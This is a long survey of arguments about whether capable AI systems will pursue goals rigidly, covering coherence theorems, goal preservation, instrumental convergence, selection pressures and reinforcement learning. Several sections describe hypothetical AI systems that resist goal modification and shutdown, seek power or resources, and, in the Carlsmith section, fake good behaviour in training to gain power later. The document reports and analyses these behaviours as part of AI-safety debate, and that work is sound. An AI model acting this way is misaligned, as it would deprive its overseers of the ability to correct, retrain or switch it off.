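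All this shows at most that an incoherent agent can lose things it values. The argument about AI needs a further step to conclude that a capable AI will not be such an agent. *There are no coherence theorems*, which rejects the argument, states this step as the premise that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue a strategy when another would serve them better.

Omohundro defends the step by comparing AI with animals and businesses. Competition and natural selection already work against irrational behaviour, but only the kinds that some rival is currently exploiting. An AI that could examine and rewrite its own design would look for every possible weakness, including those that nobody had yet exploited, and would remove them if doing so did not take too many resources. Yudkowsky is more cautious. He says that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, so even a very powerful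 system may waste something. But if humans cannot find the waste, he argues, their best predictions of the system will come from treating its preferences as coherent.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists the conditions a system must meet before it will correct itself in this way. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, stand to lose enough to make the problem a priority, and respond to the possible loss by becoming more coherent. The page concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, perhaps so weak that it often makes no difference. The strength of that pressure in practice is an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure how consistent models' errors are.

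Even Bostrom doubts that the pressure is general. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he considers an agent whose beliefs violate the laws of probability, so that a clever bookmaker could offer it a set of bets that guaranteed it a loss. If the agent expects to meet no such bookmaker, or refuses to bet, it loses little by keeping some of these beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. Much the same seems true of inconsistent preferences that never conflict in the agent's circumstances.

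If the further step is sound, a capable AI's choices will fit one utility function in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones, which is the claim about consistency. The argument also gives some support to the claim that the system uses every means it has, because a maximiser never passes up an option with higher expected utility. AI Impacts adds that consistency makes an agent more effective. For example, a company whose successive chief executives disagree may expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next, and will achieve less than it would under any one of them.

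The argument does not show that a system has a goal in the ordinary sense, since, as critics point out, any record of behaviour fits some utility function. It also does not show that a goal will last. An agent that wanted only paperclips on Monday and only staples on Tuesday could satisfy all four axioms on both days.

### Goal preservation

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Someone wants to change the function so that the robot also plays checkers. The robot expects to win 1,000 more games of chess if nothing changes, and 600 if it divides its time between the two games. After the change, it would be satisfied with a mixture of games. But it has to evaluate the change beforehand, using a utility function that counts only chess, so it prefers the 1,000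 wins and resists the change.

Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for this reason to resist changes to one's goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if its future self still has them, so it has an instrumental reason to keep them even if it places no value on constancy for its own sake. This does not apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will change whenever it learns of a better means. The chess robot would stop studying openings if it found that studying endgames won it more matches. Bostrom considers goal-content integrity even more fundamental than survival for software agents, because an agent that can make exact copies of itself may not need any particular copy to last.

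The argument is one application of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals call for the same means. One AI might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay and another only to calculate the digits of pi, but both would do better if they stayed switched on, improved their technology and acquired more energy and matter. Omohundro's chess robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. It would have reason to break into computers and rob banks to get them, because its utility function gives no weight to the harm. It would also have reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could not win games while unplugged. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, and his earlier *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) specifies that they will be present unless explicitly counteracted.

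A modest goal does not necessarily limit what a system will do to achieve it. Bostrom considers an expected-utility maximiser whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might still be slightly unsure whether it had counted correctly or whether every clip met the specification. Another check would raise the probability of success a little, and more resources would allow more checks. If checking has no downside for the system and there is nothing it would rather do, it never has a reason to stop. A small penalty for each check, or a rule that 99.9 per cent certainty is enough, would change the result.

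Omohundro and Bostrom both accept that an agent will sometimes have reason to change its goals:

- **Threats:** A system that expects destruction may accept a modification that preserves part of its original goal. Omohundro suggests that a criminal system might agree to value obeying the law in order to avoid imprisonment.
- **Trust:** An agent may miss a good bargain because nobody believes it will keep its word. It could solve the problem by adopting the keeping of promises as a final goal and letting others verify that it had done so.
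- **Deterrence:** An agent may make itself value revenge, even at a cost to itself, so that others are afraid to harm it.
- **Storage:** If part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision, the agent may delete it.
- **Goals about goals:** An agent may have the final goal of becoming the kind of agent that acts out of compassion.

In all these cases the change serves the goals the agent already has, so the reasoning still holds even though the usual conclusion does not. Bostrom observes that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what their values are. For example, someone who does not much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake later. Critics question whether AI systems will have final goals definite enough to protect.

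Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often combine: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that many agents will in fact pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Omohundro's chess robot has no such competing values because the example gives it only one goal. A system with several goals may have a reason to seek power because power is useful, but to predict whether it will, we also need to know what it would weigh against that reason.

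If the goal-preservation argument is sound, it supports the claim that a capable system never voluntarily gives up its goal, apart from the exceptions. Instrumental convergence more broadly supports the claim that the system uses every means to achieve that goal. Both arguments depend on the system having a final goal and being able to foresee how present events will affect its later behaviour. A thermostat, for example, lacks this foresight and does nothing to prevent its setting from being changed.

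### Selection

Developers could avoid much of this trouble by building systems with no goals of their own, but the selection argument is that they have strong reasons not to. Katja Grace, who is sceptical of the overall case, describes the economic incentive in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She explains that a system without goals might do almost the same intellectual work as one with them, but a person would have to look at the objective, decide what to do about it and request each piece of work. A goal-directed system makes these decisions itself. A company that needs new accounting software would rather hand over the whole job than spend a month answering questions about it.

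Training may produce goal-directed behaviour even if nobody asks for it. Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests or solving a mathematical problem. Correct results are rewarded, so training strengthens whatever tends to produce them. A model that notices a failed test, finds the fault and tries again will earn more reward than one that stops at the first error. A model that keeps undoing its own work will run out of time and earn less. This training therefore discourages some forms of incoherence directly, without the model having to notice and correct its own inconsistencies.

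Grace doubts that these incentives favour full utility maximisation. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". The rules might keep a house tidy fairly reliably, but the robot would never look for new ways to do so or try to make itself more consistent. Grace calls systems like this weak pseudo-agents. They make some outcome more likely without acting much like maximisers. She adds that employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways. If maximisers tend to cause damage, buyers have a reason to choose something weaker.

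Defenders of the selection argument reply that this depends on how difficult the task is. Fixed responses may be enough to drive a car across town. But suppose people want an AI to do something that humanity has failed to do, such as preventing every disease. A system that reliably succeeded would almost by definition have to find methods that no one had thought of, and some of these would involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.

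Competition can also make an ordinary task harder. A political party may begin with a system that places advertisements well. Once the other party has one too, the first party must beat an opponent with a powerful AI, and its system may no longer be good enough. Defenders agree that nobody would knowingly deploy a system that was sure to cause a disaster, but they worry that a method of control may work up to a certain level of ability and then fail suddenly, or that the harm may build up too slowly for people to notice.

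The selection argument mainly supports the claim that capable systems will have goals, in the sense that their behaviour reliably brings about certain outcomes. It also supports the claim that they will behave consistently across the tasks for which developers train and sell them. It gives much less support to the claim that a system will never drop a goal, because buyers want to be able to change their minds. For example, a customer who cancels an order for a website does not want the system to keep building it. Developers therefore have an incentive to make systems that stop when told to, although training that rewards only finished tasks does not teach this.

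### Competence

Another argument does not depend on what buyers want. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI researcher Nate Soares claims that being good at long tasks is more or less the same as behaving as though one wants something. By "wanting" he means little more than persistence and plasticity in Nagel's sense, and he makes no claim about feelings.

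Suppose an AI agent has to organise a conference. The venue floods, two speakers cancel, and the new venue has no kitchen. No list of instructions could cover every such combination in advance. The agent has to understand each problem, find a way around it and return to organising the conference. If its goal changed with each problem, it would not reliably achieve any goal. Grace's rule-following robot would also fail once its house contained something its rules did not cover.

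When Soares wrote the essay in 2023, AI systems were bad at large, novel engineering projects, and he was not surprised that they also seemed to want very little. Agents have since become much better at long tasks. If he is right, they should also have become better at returning to a target after something unexpected happens.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* provides some evidence of such a connection. It presents simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, three abilities that may underlie success on long tasks. Scores on a test of adaptability, modelled on work in developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. But better models tend to do better on most tests, so these correlations do not show that success requires adaptability. Adapting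 well within a task also does not show that a model would pursue the same outcome outside it.

Soares stresses that the outcome a system steers towards need not be the one its developers intended. Evolution favoured early humans who had many surviving descendants, but what those humans wanted was good meals, warm nights and the admiration of their friends, which led to descendants in the conditions of the time. An observer could have mistaken having descendants for their goal until the invention of birth control made the difference clear. An AI may similarly learn a mix of aims that coincided with success in training. If it is very good at overcoming obstacles, it may treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

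If the competence argument is sound, it supports the claims that capable systems have goals and pursue them steadily in unfamiliar situations. It also implies that they will use a wide range of means when a task is difficult enough to need them. But a system could pursue an outcome steadily for as long as a task lasts and then drop it, just as a conference organiser can deal with every obstacle until the last guest leaves and then go home. The conclusion that a system never gives up its goal therefore needs further support, such as the goal-preservation argument.

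### How rigid a dangerous system would have to be

The paperclip machine pursues one simple goal and nothing else. Many defenders of the case say that a system could be dangerous even if it had several goals or a complicated one, and pursued them with lapses and detours. They worry about a system that is good at bringing about outcomes people do not want. Soares accepts that an AI can be partly goal-oriented without being maximally so, and expects it to steer events more consistently the more its success depends on making and revising long-term plans.

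Humans are the usual example. They forget what they were doing, want incompatible things and change their minds, yet they have changed their surroundings far more than any other animal by deliberately building roads, cities and farms. They have also hunted some species to extinction without any fixed aim of doing so. Grace thinks humans may be far from perfect utility maximisers but are already similar enough to be alarming. On this view, an AI with human-like inconsistencies could still be dangerous if it were considerably more capable than the people trying to control it.

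## The case that goals can be pursued partially, flexibly and for a time

Humans can also be cited as evidence against rigid goal-seeking, because they are very capable without being single-minded. Critics think AI systems could be like this too. Some reject the mathematics behind the case for rigid goal-seeking, and others argue that even a rational agent could give up its final goal.

### A utility function for any behaviour

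According to the coherence argument, a capable system will act as an expected-utility maximiser. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that this predicts nothing by itself, because some utility function fits any behaviour at all. To construct one, take the policy that the system follows and score every possible history of the world:

U(history) = 1 if the policy would produce that history, and 0 if it would not

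Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches its left arm, then its right. Two twitches can form four sequences. If we assign a utility of 1 to left–right and 0 to the other three, the robot achieves the highest possible utility. If it had twitched right–left, we could have assigned the 1 to that sequence instead. If someone unplugs the robot, it lies still, so we assign that history a utility of 1 as well.

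By contrast, a robot with the goal of twitching as often as possible would have reason to collect spare batteries and keep people away from the plug. Both robots maximise a utility function, so we can't tell which kind of robot we have just from knowing that it maximises one.

Money pumps also don't harm an agent with this kind of utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She has spent money and ended up where she started, but she got the visit she wanted. An agent that pays for three swaps and ends up with its original item may likewise have wanted exactly that series of swaps.

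### Outcomes, predictions and inner conflicts

The claim becomes substantive again if utility may depend only on outcomes, such as how much money the agent has at the end of the day. An agent that pays 3 to get its own property back is then worse off by its own standard. But the axioms do not require anyone to care only about outcomes. A class of teenagers trading shares with pretend money might not care how much they end up with, and might trade only to move the prices on the screen to numbers they find funny. They could leave easy profits untouched without violating the axioms. If one pupil did want to win, she would soon have most of the money and the prices would start to look sensible, but this would happen because of competition for money, not because of the axioms.

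Defenders can also point out that rewarding finished tasks in training already discourages systems from going round in circles. Shah agrees that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, and objects only to deriving this from a theorem. But if the argument relies on training and competition, it becomes a version of the selection argument and applies only to systems that develop under those pressures.

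Calling a system goal-directed also has content if it helps us predict what the system would do in new situations. Shah's recipe produces a utility function only after we know the robot's policy, so it cannot help us predict the next twitch. Dennett's intentional stance, by contrast, lets us predict a chess program's next move. Some people therefore propose to call a system goal-directed only if a utility function gives the shortest or most efficient prediction of its behaviour. The twitching robot fails this test, because a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly is much shorter than one that models the world and works out which twitch has the best consequences.

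Shah replies that the test may measure our ignorance. Many people with no technical knowledge best predict their laptops' behaviour by treating the laptops as if they wanted things, but this gives them no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. The objection seems right if the test depends on who is predicting. It is weaker if the test requires predictions to stay accurate in a wide range of new situations, but then we need experiments to find out which AI systems pass.

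Grace answers Shah differently. She accepts that any behaviour could come from a coherent agent, but thinks coherence still makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. She also thinks that what goes on inside the agent matters. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the conversation, while the other is arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, with neither partner willing to give way. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

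The same can happen within a single agent. Grace describes an assistant bot that offers to buy you a gym membership for $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for a better one with morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week and cannot go to the morning classes. If the bot's only goal is to agree to things, it has done well. But if it aims both to get you a good membership and to save you money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and a competitor's bot that wastes less may replace it.

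Grace expects an agent that resolves such conflicts to end up much as it began, but less wasteful. If it wavers between valuing a red ball at ten blue balls and at fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to come to want one exact series of purchases, as Shah's construction would allow. An agent that wastes less pushes harder towards what it wants, so Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

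She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and they still make the inconsistent choices that Allais described. Attempts to become more coherent can also fail. In Grace's later essay, a creature likes apples more than bananas, bananas as much as oranges, oranges more than pears, and pears more than apples. It notices something wrong with its view of oranges and pears, so it lowers its opinion of oranges until it likes the two equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so it is no more coherent than before.

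### Preferences with gaps

Shah's objection leaves open whether agents without a utility function must lose things they value. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that they need not. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses, so the coherence argument depends on money-pump arguments, which rest on further assumptions. Thornley focuses on the money-pump argument for completeness, the axiom that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or finds them equally good.

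Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she doesn't prefer one to the other. If she found them equally good, adding a dollar to the egg would be enough to make her choose it. But she still has no preference when the dollar is added. She therefore has a gap in her preferences, which completeness does not allow.

She prefers the intact egg to the same egg with a small scratch, but she ranks the album neither above nor below the egg in either condition. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the album the same utility as the intact egg and the same utility as the scratched egg, yet give the intact egg more than the scratched one.

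Now suppose she owns the egg and knows two offers are coming. She can first swap the egg for the album, then the album for the scratched egg.

| What she does | What she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Refuses the first swap | A |
| Accepts the first swap and refuses the second | B |
| Accepts both swaps | A− |

Her preferences allow her to swap the perfect egg for the album and then the album for the scratched egg, so she may end up with a worse egg than she started with. To prevent this, Thornley suggests a rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. She turned down the perfect egg when she took the album, and the scratched egg is worse, so she now keeps the album. The rule does not force her to act against her preferences, because she never preferred the scratched egg to the album.

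The rule also works in general if she can foresee the choices ahead and her preferences are not circular. Suppose she can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule leaves her only C, which would be a sacrifice only if C were worse than B. In that case, both B and C would be worse than A, and she would have taken A at the start. She can therefore avoid sure losses without a utility function.

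The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book defending money-pump arguments, objects that the rule gives weight to the past. When the second offer comes, the perfect egg is gone and the woman must choose between the album and the scratched egg. She considers neither better than the other, so it is unclear why an egg she can no longer have should matter. Thornley replies that he is predicting what advanced AI will do, and that a rule may be useful to a system whether or not philosophers think reason requires it. People often stick to earlier decisions in a similar way, as Bratman's work on intentions describes, and a machine with a good memory could do so more reliably.

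Another objection is that following the rule gradually fills the gaps in the woman's preferences. After she has turned down the perfect egg, she acts as if she ranked the album above the scratched egg. Each refusal adds another such ranking, so in time she may be hard to distinguish from someone with complete preferences. Thornley agrees, but points out that this happens only after an agent has turned down a wide enough range of options, which could take a very long time or never happen.

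Critics have also asked for an example of a powerful and useful AI with gaps in its preferences. Such gaps need not be defects, since filling them all takes time and computing power, and filling them carelessly can make the preferences circular. The money-pump argument still rules out circular preferences, even in an agent with gaps, but it does not rule out the gaps themselves. An agent with gaps may have no reason to pay for one outcome instead of another, whereas a rigid goal-seeker takes every slight improvement.

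### Why some inconsistency may be worth keeping

As Bostrom's example of the bookmaker suggested, an agent may do best to leave some inconsistencies alone. The philosopher Adam Bales made a fuller case for this in 2023. Company boards, he observes, often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if no member has them. Suppose three members rank three plans as follows:

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
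|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose a company's board has three members, Alice, Bob and Carol, and decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Alice and Carol prefer Z to X. In theory, someone could charge the board for a series of changes that returns it to its original plan. Yet companies with such boards survive fierce competition. Presumably few people are in a position to exploit a board this way, or majority voting has advantages that make up for the risk.

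Someone could exploit an AI's inconsistent preferences only if they knew those preferences and controlled the things it wants to trade. A person in that position could usually exploit the AI more easily by lying or by using information it lacks. These methods would also work against an agent that satisfied every coherence axiom, so coherence offers less protection than it seems to.

Making preferences consistent also has drawbacks. The calculations become unmanageable if an agent distinguishes enough possible situations, and the effort could instead go into learning about, say, finance. An AI with circular preferences might not even want a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that ranks A above C will pay to exchange C for A, even though the original AI prefers C.

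Bales adds that nobody has found a money pump for the continuity axiom. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it would rather stay as it is than risk a particular disaster, however small the risk and however large the possible gain. It might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of the disaster, and also a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. The agent gets a lower risk of disaster for its penny, so it has not suffered a sure loss, though the payment may seem foolish.

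The best reply to Bales from defenders of the coherence argument is that, even if AI is not perfectly coherent, they expect it to be coherent enough that people cannot rely on its inconsistencies to switch it off. They can add that some inconsistencies, like those of Omohundro's driver, are wasteful even when nobody exploits them. Bales accepts that making AI more capable will tend to remove such waste, especially in common situations and in dealings with people who might exploit it. The disagreement is therefore about how closely an AI will resemble a maximiser, and in which situations. A system that is coherent only in situations it often meets would not support the paperclip story, in which the machine keeps following one utility function in circumstances nobody has seen before.

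### Pushing towards an outcome without maximising it

Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards an outcome without being a utility maximiser. A pseudo-agent makes the outcome more likely in a range of circumstances but does not take every opportunity to bring it about. In her view, every real goal-directed system is a pseudo-agent, because full maximisation requires more computation than any physical machine can do.

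Pseudo-agents differ in how close they come to the ideal. Grace puts the ordinary thermostat at one end. A better thermostat might adjust the heating more cleverly, and an even better one might also control the windows. A system much further along would take every well-priced opportunity to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including upgrading your house, buying research and building a mining empire. Grace doubts that a single scale captures all the differences, since a system could evaluate its options consistently without any tendency to rewrite itself.

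She imagines an economy full of pseudo-agents, one of which tries to make the retailer Walmart as profitable as possible. It forecasts demand and makes strategic plans. It does not invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, even if that would increase profits, because it behaves like someone trying to run a shop well and does not search through every possible action for the most profitable one. From outside, the systems in this economy often seem to be trying to do things, but it is hard to tell what utility function any of them has.

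A goal can also be limited in time. Grace points out that even a utility maximiser has little reason to transform the world unless it cares enough about the distant future. A player who cares only about winning her current timed chess game should not spend it raising money for better training. If an AI cares only about finishing today's accounts, it may still cut corners, but it has no use for a factory that will take ten years to build. This protection disappears if developers train AI to care about results years away so that it can manage long projects.

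### Clean and messy goal-directedness

A system might not be a maximiser because of how its abilities and goals fit together. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a report on whether AI systems might pretend to be well-behaved during training, distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed system has something like a slot for its goal and a separate engine for pursuing it, which includes the system's knowledge of the world and its ability to plan. If training replaced "make paperclips" in the slot with "make staples", the same engine would immediately start pursuing the new goal.

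In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of impulses, rules of thumb and desires that different situations activate. Carlsmith thinks humans are somewhere between the two. You can often work out how to do a completely new task once someone explains it. But you may also want a biscuit only when you walk past the jar, and reach for one before you have decided to. It is often unclear whether a person values honesty for its own sake, thinks it is useful or is honest out of habit.

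Different tasks favour different mixtures of reasoning and instinct. A system that must cope with many unfamiliar problems needs to reason about means and ends, which is a strong argument for expecting this ability in advanced AI. But reasoning is slow, so a trader with a good feel for the bond market will often do better than one who thinks through every trade, although her instincts might be wrong if she switched to cryptocurrencies. Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AI to rely on such shortcuts to some extent, because its resources and experience will also be limited.

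Messiness makes it harder to give a system a new goal. Carlsmith compares two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Fred enjoys the work for its own sake. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. They are equally strong and clever, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will hesitate to push the animals into their cages and will be distracted by disgust. If an AI's values affect its skills in this way, training cannot replace its goal without changing anything else.

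This matters for scheming, meaning here that a model behaves well in training as part of a long-term plan to gain power. A chat model can earn much of its reward with a good sense of what users want. A scheming model must also reason that behaving well now will help it later, and be ready to stop when the plan calls for it. Carlsmith thinks this may require cleaner goal-directedness than the tasks themselves do. But many successful people work for the money in jobs they dislike, and spies work for governments they despise, so a mind with less clean goal-directedness can also follow such a plan.

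How a messy system behaves in an unfamiliar situation depends on which of its tendencies the situation triggers. We should expect it to miss opportunities that a maximiser would take, and to pursue an aim vigorously in one setting and hardly at all in another. This makes a sudden, perfectly organised attempt to seize power less likely, but the system can still do serious harm, and Carlsmith stresses that messiness is compatible with seeking power. Messiness may also make harmful behaviour harder to predict, because we cannot infer the system's behaviour from a single goal.

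### Whether a rational agent can change its final goal

A pseudo-agent could still pursue the same outcome intermittently forever, so these arguments leave open whether a goal will last. According to the goal-preservation argument, a rational agent rejects any change of goal because it judges the change by its current goal. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument and gives a second version, in which an agent can justify changing a goal only if the change serves a higher goal. No goal is higher than the final goal, so the agent could never justify changing it. Totschnig notes that this conclusion inspires both fear that a paperclip machine would never abandon its goal and hope that an AI successfully taught to serve humanity would never stop serving it.

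Totschnig considers neither of two obvious objections to the view that an AI would never change its final goal decisive. The first is that people sometimes change what they live for, as when someone devoted to politics gives it up for her family. Defenders of the view reply that evolution has given humans an inconsistent jumble of drives, so such people never had a truly final goal. The second is that turning the whole universe into paperclips seems unintelligent. Defenders reply that we should not expect a machine to share our sense of the absurd.

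Totschnig's own objection is that an agent's goals depend on its understanding of the world, which changes as it learns. Part of the objection concerns what a goal means. Suppose an AI is about to turn the last people and the last sheet of paper into paperclips. Nobody could then use them to clip anything, so it is not obvious that they would still be paperclips. Specifying their shape and size would not completely remove the problem. Even the metre is defined in terms of light, a vacuum and the second, which belong to physical theories that might turn out to be wrong. If someone had told us centuries ago to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed in, we would now have to decide how to interpret the instruction.

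The other part concerns whether a goal is worth pursuing. Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and would adopt only goals that it considered valid. Philosophers have variously traced values to the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will, and Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever view is right. A self-driving car cannot change its goal, because it learns only about traffic. He concludes that we need not fear a general AI that single-mindedly makes paperclips, but also cannot count on one to serve us permanently.

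Defenders can accept much of what Totschnig says about meaning. An AI that decides that useless bits of wire are not paperclips has refined its goal, and may pursue the refined version just as rigidly, though it would at least have to leave some paper for the clips to hold. Totschnig replies that the new interpretation could be so unexpected that, for practical purposes, the AI has chosen its own goal. That would make its behaviour harder to control, but no less rigid once it had settled on an interpretation.

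Totschnig's claim about validity would weaken the finality argument more, but it also assumes more. An agent can know that a goal has no justification and still want to pursue it, just as a person can be persuaded by every argument against eating meat and still eat it. Bostrom holds that an intelligent agent could have more or less any final goal, so he would expect an AI to understand our objections to making paperclips without being motivated by them. Totschnig therefore needs a reason to think that an AI would care about validity. Humans often do, but that might be a human peculiarity that we should not project onto machines.

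Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, replies to Totschnig from a computer science perspective. She argues that a fixed utility function can allow very flexible behaviour. An AI whose highest function is to serve humanity might make paperclips as a means to this, then choose something else to make when it judges that there are enough. Its highest function would not have changed, although many observers would say that it had chosen a new goal. Dennis also points out that goals in AI are not always quantities to maximise. In systems that plan with symbols, a goal is usually a state of affairs that the system either has or has not brought about, such as "enough paper clips".

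She rejects the finality argument as well, because it assumes that the agent can predict the effects of its actions perfectly. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world, so no agent can have one. An agent that would never knowingly change its utility function might therefore do so by mistake. Since exact calculation is difficult, developers may also build systems that decide in other ways, and some of these might change their utility function deliberately. A capable agent could make accidental changes rarer, for example by testing a modification on a copy of itself, but it could not rule them out.

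Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question whether giving up a goal is irrational. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but argue that instrumental rationality requires only that an agent take the means to the goals it has. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot gives up its goal of winning at chess. It then makes no effort to win, but it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it still has. They find no moment at which abandoning the goal was irrational.

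This is convincing if the goal lapses on its own. It is less convincing if the robot decides on Monday to reprogram itself overnight, because its goal on Monday is still to win at chess, and reprogramming itself is a poor way to do that. Even if accepting the change would not be irrational, a robot built to take whichever action its present utility function ranks highest will refuse it. The timing problem therefore removes one reason to think that every rational agent must protect its goals, but gives no reassurance about a machine with that design.

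### From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

A lasting goal would be most dangerous in a system that seized power to achieve it. Thorstad accepts that power would help agents with many different goals, but finds that the leading arguments do not show that many kinds of AI systems would pursue power until humanity permanently lost control.

One of these arguments starts from misalignment, which roughly means having goals that people would not want an AI to have. Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would pose little threat. To be catastrophic, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value some other goal so much that achieving it could outweigh that disempowerment.

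Defenders often illustrate such an AI with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to test treatments faster. Thorstad thinks this might happen if engineers had to write the goal as a bare formula, but language models already understand instructions better than that. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would use this method, and it said it would not because of the unnecessary harm. The answer shows that the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do if given the task, since a system can state a moral limit and still break it.

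A second argument is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of decision problems, an agent does best by keeping its options open under most reward functions. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and stay in one of two places there. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and being off gets the highest value in only two of them. In the other four, the agent does better to stay on. Turner and colleagues suggest that agents will therefore tend to resist being switched off, and conjecture that they will gather resources at other agents' expense.

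Thorstad replies with an invented place called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with ten harmless states. In each state the agent counts a different flock of sheep, and it can move freely among the states but never leave Dreamland. Ten of the twelve final outcomes are now in Dreamland, so if we shuffle twelve different values among the outcomes, the highest value falls there five times out of six. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to spend eternity counting sheep, and we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If this seems absurd because an intelligent agent would see that the flocks are much the same, then counting outcomes was not a good guide to its behaviour.

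The deeper difficulty is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on a shuffled version of them. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street and would not rob her. If we listed many other crimes he could commit against her, most ways of shuffling his values would favour one of those crimes, but the longer list would not make him any more likely to commit one. His upbringing and his capacity to learn made some values much more likely than others. Training may do the same for an AI, so a forecast of its behaviour has to account for how it learns.

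Other philosophers have found that the conclusion needs stronger assumptions. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to study what agents would do if their desires were selected at random. In later work that Thorstad discusses, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans could close some options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic problem that we can't say power promotes most goals until we have an account of what promoting a goal means. It examines accounts based on probability and on fit, and finds that neither adequately supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

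Defenders can reply that they don't need to show that a wide range of AI systems would seek power without limit, as Thorstad requires, because one sufficiently capable system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Turner and colleagues' theorem may also still serve as a warning, because if many possible goals would make power useful, developers who choose or train a goal carelessly have many ways to go wrong. But how often and how badly they go wrong depends on what training teaches a system to pursue.

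## What reinforcement-learning agents learn to do

Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner, who had led the work on keeping options open, argued that a reward strengthens whatever in the network led to it. He thought this usually leaves the network with a collection of tendencies suited to particular situations, rather than a desire for reward. If so, we have to test what a system learned to find out its goal, because we can't infer it from what its developers rewarded.

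### What a single reward changes

A network's weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input, and training consists of adjusting them. In REINFORCE, the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, the network takes an action a in situation x, receives a reward, and changes its weights by this amount:

step size × reward × gradient of log π(a | x)

The gradient is the direction that most quickly makes the action more likely in that situation. A large reward moves the weights far in this direction, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes the same method for language models, where x is a question, a is a complete answer, and the reward depends on whether the final result is correct.

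Suppose a tiny network can go left or right, and a coin always lies to the right. The network has two weights, which both start at 0. One favours going towards the coin, and the other favours going right whatever is there. The network goes right with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−score)), where score = (coin weight × c) + right weight

and c is 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. At first the score is 0, so the probability is 0.5. The network happens to go right, reaches the coin and receives a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, each weight goes up by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The score is now 1, and the probability of going right is 0.73. After many more rewards, both weights might reach 3, and the network would go right 99.8 per cent of the time.

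If someone puts the coin on the left, the score is −3 + 3 = 0, and the network is equally likely to go left or right. Going towards the coin and going right had always earned the same reward, so training strengthened both tendencies equally. In a real network, one tendency is usually easier to learn and grows faster. The reward affected only the size of each weight change. It was never an input to the network, and no weight represents a desire for it.

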